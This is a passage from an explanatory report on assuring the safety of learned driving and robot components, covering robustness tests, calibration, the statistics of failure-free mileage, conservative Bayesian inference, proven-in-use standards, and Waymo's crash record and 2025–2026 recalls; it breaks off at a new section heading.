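A component is robust if it still performs well when its input changes in ways that should not matter. The braking rule has a sharp boundary, but every engineer can see where it is. At 20 metres per second, the taxi brakes for a person 39 metres away but not for one 41 metres away. A neural network has many such boundaries, in places that nobody chose. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) cites a 2019 study in which researchers fooled networks by changing a single pixel.

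More recent evidence comes from robots. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested several VLA models on simulated tasks while changing one aspect of the scene or the input at a time. One, WorldVLA, completed 79.1% of the original tasks. It completed 29.4% with different lighting, 12.2% with noise in the input, and 0.3% with a different camera viewpoint.

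The researchers found large differences between models, and WorldVLA is only one of them. Still, few people would expect a robot that succeeds four times out of five to fail almost completely when somebody moves its camera. A car's camera can also shift slightly, for example when a garage replaces the windscreen.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Underspecification means that many different networks perform about equally well on the training data and the usual tests but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) described the problem in image classifiers and medical systems. Networks that differed only in their random seed, which controls the chance elements of training, performed substantially differently on corrupted images. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), three models gave identical answers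 to most questions about a set of pictures while relying on different visual features.

Models that score alike on an ordinary test can perform differently when conditions change. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compared seven VLA models on robot tasks, first under normal conditions and then with disturbances to the images, instructions or movements. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of the normal tests and CogACT in 94%, but with the disturbances their success rates fell to about 50% and 58%. The two models differ in design as well as in training, so this comparison is looser than one between copies of one model trained with different random seeds. Even so, a buyer who saw only the normal results might reasonably have treated them as equals.

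*CLOVER* (2026) reports training a driving planner with three random seeds and getting scores that differed by less than 0.02 points on a standard driving benchmark. This suggests that the benchmark score is stable across seeds. But underspecified networks also agree on the usual test, so only a test under conditions that the benchmark leaves out could show whether the three planners behave alike there.

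### Confidence scores

A detector attaches a score to each object it reports. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are correct. Calibration matters if a planner uses the scores, for example to brake hard for a person detection scored 0.95 and only slow down for one scored 0.5.

Mahin and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted each detector's reports into groups with similar scores and compared each group's average score with the share that was correct:

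ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total reports) × |share correct − average score|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means that the confidence scores in each group match the results. The detector DETR had an ECE of 0.44 on clear days and 0.58 at night, so its scores at night differed from its results by an average of 58 percentage points. Errors this large make the scores nearly useless to a planner.

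YOLO11m's ECE was only 0.021 on clear days and fell to 0.014 at night. Its confidence scores became slightly more accurate even though it missed more people, finding barely a third of them at night. ECE covers only the objects a detector reports, so a missed person adds nothing to the error. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) describes this as a major gap in research on safe driving. Ordinary detectors give no explicit measure of uncertainty for areas where they report nothing, so a planner may treat those areas as safe to drive into.

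### Errors that spread

A later stage can turn a small error into a large one if it assumes the earlier stage's output is correct. In the Tempe crash, each time the software reclassified the woman, it also erased the history it needed to predict her path. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) warns that miscalibrated confidence scores can similarly make tracking and planning brittle.

Errors also affect later decisions, since a car's movements change what its cameras see next. In an open-loop test, researchers run a planner on recordings of human driving and compare its proposed path with what the driver did. If the planner steers half a metre towards the kerb, the next recorded image still shows the view from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the planner commands, so the planner has to deal with the results of its mistake. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous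 Driving* (2026) gives this as one reason the two kinds of test produce conflicting results.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results and found eight planners with complete scores from both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The overall scores ranked the planners similarly but not identically, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The open-loop score for avoiding collisions had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop success, which could easily arise by chance among eight planners. The closed-loop test penalises slow driving, so part of the mismatch has little to do with danger. But a developer could not safely assume that a planner with few collisions on recordings will do well when its own decisions determine where the car goes.

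### One network from camera to steering

Many newer planners are end-to-end systems, in which a single network, or several trained together, turns sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. This leaves engineers with fewer intermediate outputs to inspect. The Tempe investigators could trace how the software's classifications changed because it had recorded them, but a network that goes straight from images to steering produces no such classifications to record.

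Some end-to-end systems keep part of the modular structure. UniAD, for example, also outputs detected objects and their predicted movements. Of the five systems compared in *DriveE2E* (2025), VAD came closest to the recorded human paths, but UniAD drove best in closed-loop simulation, where it succeeded in only 47% of its tests. Participants in the seminar reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues expected modular or layered designs to be easier to explain than black boxes, but left open how much performance developers should give up for easier explanation.

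An intermediate output helps an investigator only if it affected the decision. Similarly, a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that supposedly led to a detection, helps only if those parts affected the detection. Researchers can check this by hiding the marked pixels and measuring how far the detector's score drops. But the score may drop simply because an image with missing pieces is unlike the training images. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) raises this problem and notes that earlier studies had not examined whether such checks remain stable across driving conditions. Investigators would most want an explanation after a failure in unfamiliar conditions, where its reliability is least certain.

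VLA models add another difficulty. They accept instructions in ordinary language and can attempt a wide range of tasks, so testers have to consider different wordings as well as different scenes. In *Colosseum V2*, paraphrasing the instructions lowered the success rate of a VLA model called π0.5 by an average of 19% with one arm and 24% with two. A smaller drop would not necessarily mean that a model handles paraphrasing better, because the instructions may have no effect on what it does, as with ACT. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) adds that success rates can hide changes in how a robot moves. For example, a taxi that mounted the kerb but still reached its destination would count as a success if that were the only measure.

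All these VLA results come from robot arms, many of them simulated, so the percentages should not be applied to cars. In *Colosseum V2*, a check on real hardware showed similar overall trends but not identical success rates.

Retraining makes the behaviour of any learned component harder to track. An engineer who changes the 2 in the braking rule to a 3 knows she has changed only the distance at which the taxi brakes. Retraining can change weights throughout a network, including those that affect behaviour the engineer did not mean to alter.

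*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) shows how much chance can affect a learned controller's results. Researchers trained a small VLA model, SmolVLA, four times on the same 50 demonstrations of a robot-arm task. The four versions succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference, and no version was consistently better when the researchers varied the number of demonstrations. Two versions of another controller, Diffusion Policy, failed at their first grasp, but one recovered and reached the ball in 7 of 10 attempts, while the other did so in only 2 of 20. The FAA would require developers to assure each retrained version before release, which would limit how often they can release updates.

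### Isn't a frozen network deterministic?

Developers can freeze a network before release so that its weights no longer change. The FAA calls this "learned AI" and treats it separately from "learning AI", which continues to change in service. A frozen network is a fixed calculation, so an engineer might reasonably ask why testers can't treat it like any other program.

A frozen detector, meaning one that is no longer being trained, gives the same result for the same image, apart from small differences in how computers do the arithmetic. Testers can replay an image that caused a failure and check whether a new version still fails. Rueß and Burton blame non-determinism for making AI systems hard to test, but that doesn't explain the difficulty well for a frozen detector. A complete machine is less repeatable. In the robot-arm study, the same trained controller got different scores in two tests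 with the ball in the same ten places. Slight changes in light or position can cause such differences, and some controllers also use random numbers when they run.

No two images of a street are identical, so repeatability is of limited use to the taxi's passengers. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to test them all, but the braking rule needs only a few tests because its code shows which inputs it treats alike. Correct braking at 30 and 39 metres is enough to show an engineer that the taxi will brake correctly at 35. If a detector finds people in grey and black coats, nobody can be sure it will find someone in dark blue, unless a mathematical proof covers the change.

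The engineer's certainty about 35 metres comes from explainability, the ability to say why a component gives its output and therefore what it will do in untested cases. Reproducing a failure by replaying the image does not provide that ability. Troubitsyna and colleagues ask whether reproducing a failure should be enough or whether investigators must also find its root cause. Reproduction may be enough for a minor fault. But if a taxi has hit somebody, its developer needs to know the cause, because otherwise nobody can tell who else is at risk.

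A learned component can be statistically predictable even if nobody can explain its outputs or reproduce them exactly. Suppose testers photograph 400 wheelchair users at dusk, chosen at random from those the taxi would meet on its streets, and the detector misses 40. Its miss rate for wheelchair users at dusk is probably between 7% and 13%, even though nobody can say why it missed those 40 or whom it will miss next. The estimate applies only to that version of the detector, on those streets and in that light. Testers would need a much larger sample to support a claim that the detector misses only one person in a million.

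## How much operating experience would show that a system is safe?

To show that a detector misses no more than one person in a million, testers would need about three million encounters without a miss. The same arithmetic applies to a whole taxi, aircraft or ship. It gives the minimum operating experience needed to establish a target failure rate without other evidence.

### Three divided by the target

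Suppose the driverless taxi has a probability p of a serious failure in each mile, and failures in different miles are independent. The probability that it drives one mile without a serious failure is 1 − p, so the probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn).

A developer who wants to rule out failure rates of p or worse can keep driving until a taxi that bad would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

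e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Confidence of 95% means that a taxi with a failure rate above p would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a taxi that passes has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe about the taxi before the test.

A computer program can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out and handles any given input either correctly or incorrectly. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that the faults are there from the start, but inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order, so failures occur at random.

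The table applies the formula to three targets, on the assumption that the taxis and aircraft operate continuously and the taxis travel at 25 miles (40 km) an hour.

| Target | Failure-free experience needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One collision in 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km | 4 months with 100 taxis |
| 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 taxis |
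| One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 340 years with 1,000 aircraft |

The collision target is only an illustration. The target for deaths comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would show that a car matches human drivers on that measure.

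These distances are minimums because they assume a perfect record. One death during the test would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit. That takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Cars ten times safer would have to drive ten times as far to reach that number of deaths.

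Even decades of service without a failure would not show that an aircraft system meets a target of one failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends that target as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But those figures imply that the fleet flies only about 100 million hours in total, a thirtieth of what the formula requires.

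Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, took a stricter example of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If testers ran 10,000 copies of the system at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Fixing each fault as it appears makes a system more reliable, but the gains slow as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the developer needs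 another long run without failures to be confident in it.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall their blunt summary of the software standard then used in certifying airliners: regulators required a very low failure probability, nobody could prove it, so regulators accepted some other, insufficient method. Some colleagues called this a caricature, while others used the same mathematics to defend the standard, arguing that it makes no sense to demand proof that nobody can supply. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits that people had read into their work, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what testing can establish depends on the system. A simple shutdown device that testers can exercise thousands of times a day is very different from a flight control computer.

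### When the formula applies

The formula treats every mile as a separate trial with the same odds. In practice, hazards come in clusters. If a taxi's detector fails on wet roads at night, a million dry miles in July mostly test how the taxi handles dry weather, so they amount to far fewer than a million separate trials.

All the testing behind a reliability claim must also use one version of the software, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Developers of driverless cars release new versions often. If miles driven on earlier versions don't count, an assessor may never reach 275 million miles.

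Finally, the test conditions have to match those in which people will use the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability differs considerably from one user to another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into one for another. If a developer collects her miles on wide suburban roads, she has measured the taxi's safety only for that kind of road.

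### Conservative Bayesian inference

Road tests are rarely the only evidence that a system is safe. Engineers may also have checked the design and proved parts of the software correct, and Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine this evidence with the test results. Before the test, she assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. This distribution is called the prior, and she updates it with the test results. With few or no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete prior for a new kind of machine.

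Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. Many different priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to autonomous vehicles. Their assessor has to state:

- the engineering goal, ε, which is the failure rate the developers aimed for. In their main example it is about one death in 9 billion miles, a hundred times better than US drivers;
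- her confidence, θ, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal;
- a floor, the lowest failure rate any car could have. They use one death in 10^15 miles, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.

Suppose the car then drives n miles without a death, and the assessor wants to claim that its death rate is below p. To find the worst case, imagine a sceptic who may arrange her beliefs in any way that respects what she has said. The sceptic puts all of θ exactly at the goal, since she never claimed the car was better than that. He puts the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, just above p. A car there is unacceptable, yet it is more likely to produce a clean record than any car that is worse still. Zhao and colleagues proved that no other arrangement gives a lower result:

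confidence = θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

If p is set to the human death rate, an assessor who was 90% confident beforehand needs 69 million miles, about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, while one who was only 10% confident needs 476 million.

Most of the reduction in required driving comes from the prior. To move from 90% to 95% confidence, an assessor needs only evidence that is about twice as likely from a good car as from a bad one. If she had started at 95%, the formula would require no driving. The question then becomes what could make anyone 90% sure, before road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

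Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify them by established methods. The assessor would then look at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to have no dangerous faults. For a novel technology, there may be few or no such systems. CBI cannot supply the missing history, but it requires the assessor to write down how much she relies on it, so a regulator can challenge the number. It also prevents her from using these beliefs to support a death rate below the engineering goal, however far the car drives.

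The method becomes much more demanding after a death. The sceptic can now set θ to its lowest allowed value and suppose that a good car would kill someone only once in 10^15 miles, which makes a death almost impossible to explain unless the car is bad. Zhao and colleagues considered a claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one death. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with all failure rates equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles, but CBI with 90% prior confidence requires 3.9 billion.

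The worst prior also depends on what is being assessed. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit on the failure rate differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and an assessor who uses one in place of the other will get an answer that is too optimistic.

### Records that leave out the type of failure

A cautious method can still mislead if the failure records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a safety monitor that either allows or blocks each movement the car plans. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe movement (a false alarm) or allowing a dangerous one (a miss). A coarse record gives only the total number of failures.

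Companies have practical reasons for keeping coarse records. When the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To tell which, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done if the monitor hadn't intervened, and the answer depends on the model they use.

Until the monitor fails, every version of the calculation requires the same number of correct decisions, whether or not it accounts for the type of failure. After one failure, the required numbers differ. In one example, a monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the type of failure would conclude that roughly 10 billion more correct decisions restore her 95% confidence. If she takes the type into account, she needs about 10 trillion.

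The gap arises because knowing the type of failure lets the sceptic make more damaging assumptions. If the failure was a miss, he can suppose that nearly all of a good monitor's errors are false alarms, so one miss counts heavily against this monitor. If the assessor has stated a floor only for the total failure rate, and not for each type, the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor never misses, and then no amount of later success restores her confidence.

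Salako and Muhammad suggest that assessors who have only coarse records repeat the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and report the lowest result. The paper's targets are illustrative and apply to one component's decisions, so they can't be converted into miles or deaths. But Uber's braking delay reduced false alarms at the risk of braking too late, and a log that counted both kinds of error together would have hidden that choice.

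The two researchers also tested the assumption of independence. When their assessor had some doubt about it, her worst-case confidence first rose as the failure-free record grew, then fell towards zero. A very long run without failures can mean either that the monitor is good or that conditions stayed easy throughout.

### Waymo's record

The largest record of driving with nobody at the wheel comes from Waymo, a US robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

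| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |

A count of three is small enough for chance to matter. An exact Poisson interval around it runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which would put the true reduction between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right. Chance alone can't explain the difference, and the more serious doubts concern the benchmark.

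Waymo's researchers built the benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where the taxis drive. They kept only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. They counted vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so mixing the two measures would make the taxis look almost twice as bad as they are. They included crashes regardless of who was at fault.

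The researchers took Waymo's crash data from the reports that US regulators require from operators of driverless cars. Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers raised the human rate for injuries to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. They did not adjust the rate for serious injuries, so the 95% is probably a slight underestimate.

Other choices may favour Waymo. A crash counts as serious only if the police report it as serious, and Waymo records the severity as unknown when it can't get the report in time. Counting three such cases as serious would double the total, although the reduction would still be about 90%. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Beating that average is good for public health, but it doesn't show that the taxi drives better than a sober, attentive person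 in a new car. People can also help the taxis remotely in unusual situations, so the record reflects the whole service, not just the software.

Waymo's study of its first 56.7 million miles was peer reviewed and published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The reviewers could judge the method, but almost four-fifths of Waymo's present mileage came after the miles they reviewed. Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash report, so outsiders can repeat the calculations and try other benchmarks, though they still depend on the company's reports of what happened.

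The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models. The second figure weakens the objection about old cars. Waymo describes the study as still under peer review, and the study is not fully independent because Waymo took part in it.

### Why deaths are harder to judge than injuries

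At the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Taxis no safer than human drivers would have had no deaths over that distance about one time in 20. The expected number of injuries is over a thousand, so a real difference in injury rates shows up clearly.

Waymo counts deaths as serious injuries but doesn't say how many of the three or so crashes were fatal. The limits that can be put on the fatal crash rate vary considerably with that number. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

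| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 per 100 million miles |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even if Waymo's taxis had had no fatal crashes, they would need a few million more miles to show that they match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate is a rough comparison because it includes motorcycles, lorries and freeway driving across the whole country.

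Under CBI, assessors with different prior confidence can reach very different conclusions from the same record. If there were no fatal crashes, then by Zhao and colleagues' formula, with their goal of one death in 9 billion miles, an assessor who was 90% confident beforehand could be over 99% confident that the taxis beat the human rate. An assessor who was 10% confident beforehand would reach only 67%.

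After a single fatal crash, the first assessor would have almost no confidence if she kept the floor of one death in 10^15 miles, but she would be about 61% confident if she raised it to one in 10 billion miles. The higher floor seems more sensible here. Zhao and colleagues justify the lower one by rare mechanical failures, but Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a speeding driver can hit even a perfect taxi stopped at a red light.

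A service with 95% fewer serious crashes probably also has fewer deaths, but this assumes that the taxis' crashes turn fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes do. A human driver who sees a pedestrian late usually brakes, which reduces the speed of the impact. Uber's car was still travelling at 63 km/h when it killed the woman in Tempe. If a driverless car has few crashes but barely brakes before some of them, its injury record could make it look safer than it is.

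Waymo's total also combines many software versions. The company argues that this is normal in vehicle safety studies and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare. Both points are fair, but the result is an average over past versions, most of them recent, rather than a test of the current one.

### Shorter records

Few developers have driven close to 271 million miles, and even Waymo has driven far fewer in some places. In Atlanta, its taxis had driven 8.6 million miles with no serious-injury crashes, which the company reports as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had none about 15% of the time.

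When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles, with trained operators ready to take over. Human drivers would have about 0.3 serious-injury crashes over that distance, based on Waymo's current average benchmark. A company with a similar record today could truthfully advertise no serious injuries, but so could about three in four companies whose cars had driven the same distance and were only as safe as the average driver.

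Aircraft and ships accumulate experience far more slowly. Even without the two battery failures, the Boeing 787 fleet's first 52,000 hours would have supported an upper limit of only about one failure in 17,000 hours, far weaker than Boeing's prediction of one in 10 million. Ten uncrewed ships, each at sea for 5,000 hours a year, would need ten years without an accident to support a limit of one accident in about 170,000 hours, or one per ship every 33 years. If they spent those years on the same ferry crossing, the limit would apply only to that crossing.

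## Does past experience still count after the system or its surroundings change?

Engineers routinely reuse old service records because starting again after every change would be impractical for most products. The usual argument, called "proven in use", is that a component is safe enough because of its record in earlier service. Whether that argument holds depends on how much has changed since then.

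### What a proven-in-use argument requires

Suppose a supplier has sold the same brake controller for a family car for years, and a developer wants to use it in her driverless taxi. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 26262, the standard for cars, both let her use the controller's record in use to replace some of the evidence that a newly developed controller would need.

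Under IEC 61508, the record of past use must belong to one specific configuration of a component with a clearly limited function. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as, or close to, the new ones, and the developer must analyse and test any differences. ISO 26262 has similar requirements. The supplier must have tracked versions and field problems throughout the service period, and the developer must show that any later change does not affect safety.

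The standards also indicate how many hours of service are enough. Both use the rule of three, which divides 3 by the target failure rate for 95% confidence, but ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which lowers the 3 to 1.2. The table lists the hours required without a relevant failure for each standard's levels, from least to most demanding. Levels in the same row are not equivalent.

| Level | IEC 61508, continuous operation, 95% confidence | ISO 26262, 70% confidence |
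|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 / ASIL A | 3 million hours | 12 million hours |
| SIL 2 / ASIL B | 30 million hours | 120 million hours |
| SIL 3 / ASIL C | 300 million hours | 120 million hours |
| SIL 4 / ASIL D | 3 billion hours | 1.2 billion hours |

A supplier with a million cars on the road, each driven 400 hours a year, would reach 1.2 billion hours in three years. A robotaxi company has far fewer hours. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come to about 11 million hours, slightly too few for the lowest ISO 26262 level even if one version of the software had driven them all without an incident. The standard also counts any reported failure that could have violated a safety goal as an incident, even if no one was hurt.

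Frequent updates make this much harder, even when they apply lessons learned in service. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, a version in service for seven weeks accumulates about 560,000 hours, less than a twentieth of what ASIL A requires. A developer could try to count the previous version's hours as well by showing that the new version behaves the same in every way that affects safety. An engineer can often show this for a small edit to ordinary code, but rarely for a retrained network.

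Familiar software can also become novel without any change to its code. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which used guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. One routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format with a maximum of 32,767. Engineers had left the conversion unprotected because the number could not get that large on Ariane 4's path. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, the number overflowed, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed a moment earlier. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence about the software on Ariane 4's path, but nobody had tested it on Ariane 5's.

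### Five recalls in a year

In a US recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect and supplies a remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update. Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 show what happened when its software or surroundings changed. The figures in the table come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA and, for the two November recalls, from press reports, including *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

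| Recall | Filed | Problem | Systems covered | Events behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations |
| 26E026 | Spring 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 described |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 described |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 |
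| 26E087 | November 2026 | Moving off against a police officer's signal | 4,488 | 1 collision |

In the three filings from before November, Waymo estimated that 100% of the systems covered had the defect. A bad batch of brake pads affects only some cars, but every taxi running the same software has the same fault.

### School buses and a new software release

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo had also designed its taxis not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that a release dated 20 August 2025 brought these two aims into conflict by changing how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on.

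Earlier versions already had the feature for priority vehicles, but it caused this behaviour only after the prediction method changed. As on Ariane 5, existing code became dangerous because the system around it had changed.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus's stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent a fix to the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. It reported no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, including one in which a student was still in the road. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at the times in question, as requested, and whether it would file a recall. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that, according to the district, at least five of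 the violations came after the fix. Waymo claimed the update had made its taxis better than human drivers in this situation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

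The fix may have helped even though most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the fix, and nearly twelve more months passed before the query. If the fix had halved the number of incidents per month, about three quarters of them would still have come afterwards, even before allowing for school holidays or a growing fleet. The later incidents do show that the fix did not end the problem. According to the small blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA marked the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much the fix helped.

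The question also raises doubts about the recall process, which regulators designed for parts that a garage replaces once. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo would welcome further talks on how recall procedures should apply to software that companies keep updating.

### Flooded roads

Waymo was also expanding to new cities with different weather. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross. The taxi slowed but kept going, as Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another empty taxi had ended up in high water on 4 April, according to Traffic Technology Today.

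The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before the fleet encountered deep water on fast roads often enough to reveal it.

Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day that narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep taxis away from places and times with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. NHTSA accepted the filing but told Waymo to submit an amended report once it could describe the final remedy. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributes the suspension to extreme weather and taxis driving into flooded areas.

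Narrowing the domain is a sensible first step because it doesn't require the car to learn anything, but someone has to predict where the water will be. The May suspension suggests that Waymo's first restrictions were too narrow. The company then adopted a restriction that needed much less precise forecasting.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to some passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Freeways have few pedestrians and no crossings, but traffic moves faster, and road crews close lanes with signs and cones.

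In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which taxis drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's handling of closures. On 18 May, seven taxis drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It attributed these events to the software failing to recognise the construction zone or putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

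Waymo's June recall brought a software update that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the taxi when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information on planned roadworks and let remote staff help more. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless vehicles had the update.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three taxis entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a taxi tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

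California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the state's driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all California freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety", which it based on vehicles repeatedly entering zones where workers and equipment were present. The department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban will last until the company shows that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

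Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It stopped freeway service in its other markets too, but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy, so the taxis are staying off freeways for now. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes Waymo describing the two November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving environments.

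Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are harmless. If nearly one in four ended in a collision, a run of eleven without one would still occur 5% of the time. The events were also not independent. Of the 24 that Waymo listed in the two freeway recalls, 15 took place on three days. If one taxi misreads a row of cones, a second with the same software will probably make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver may read the cones correctly even if the first did not.

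### An officer out of sight

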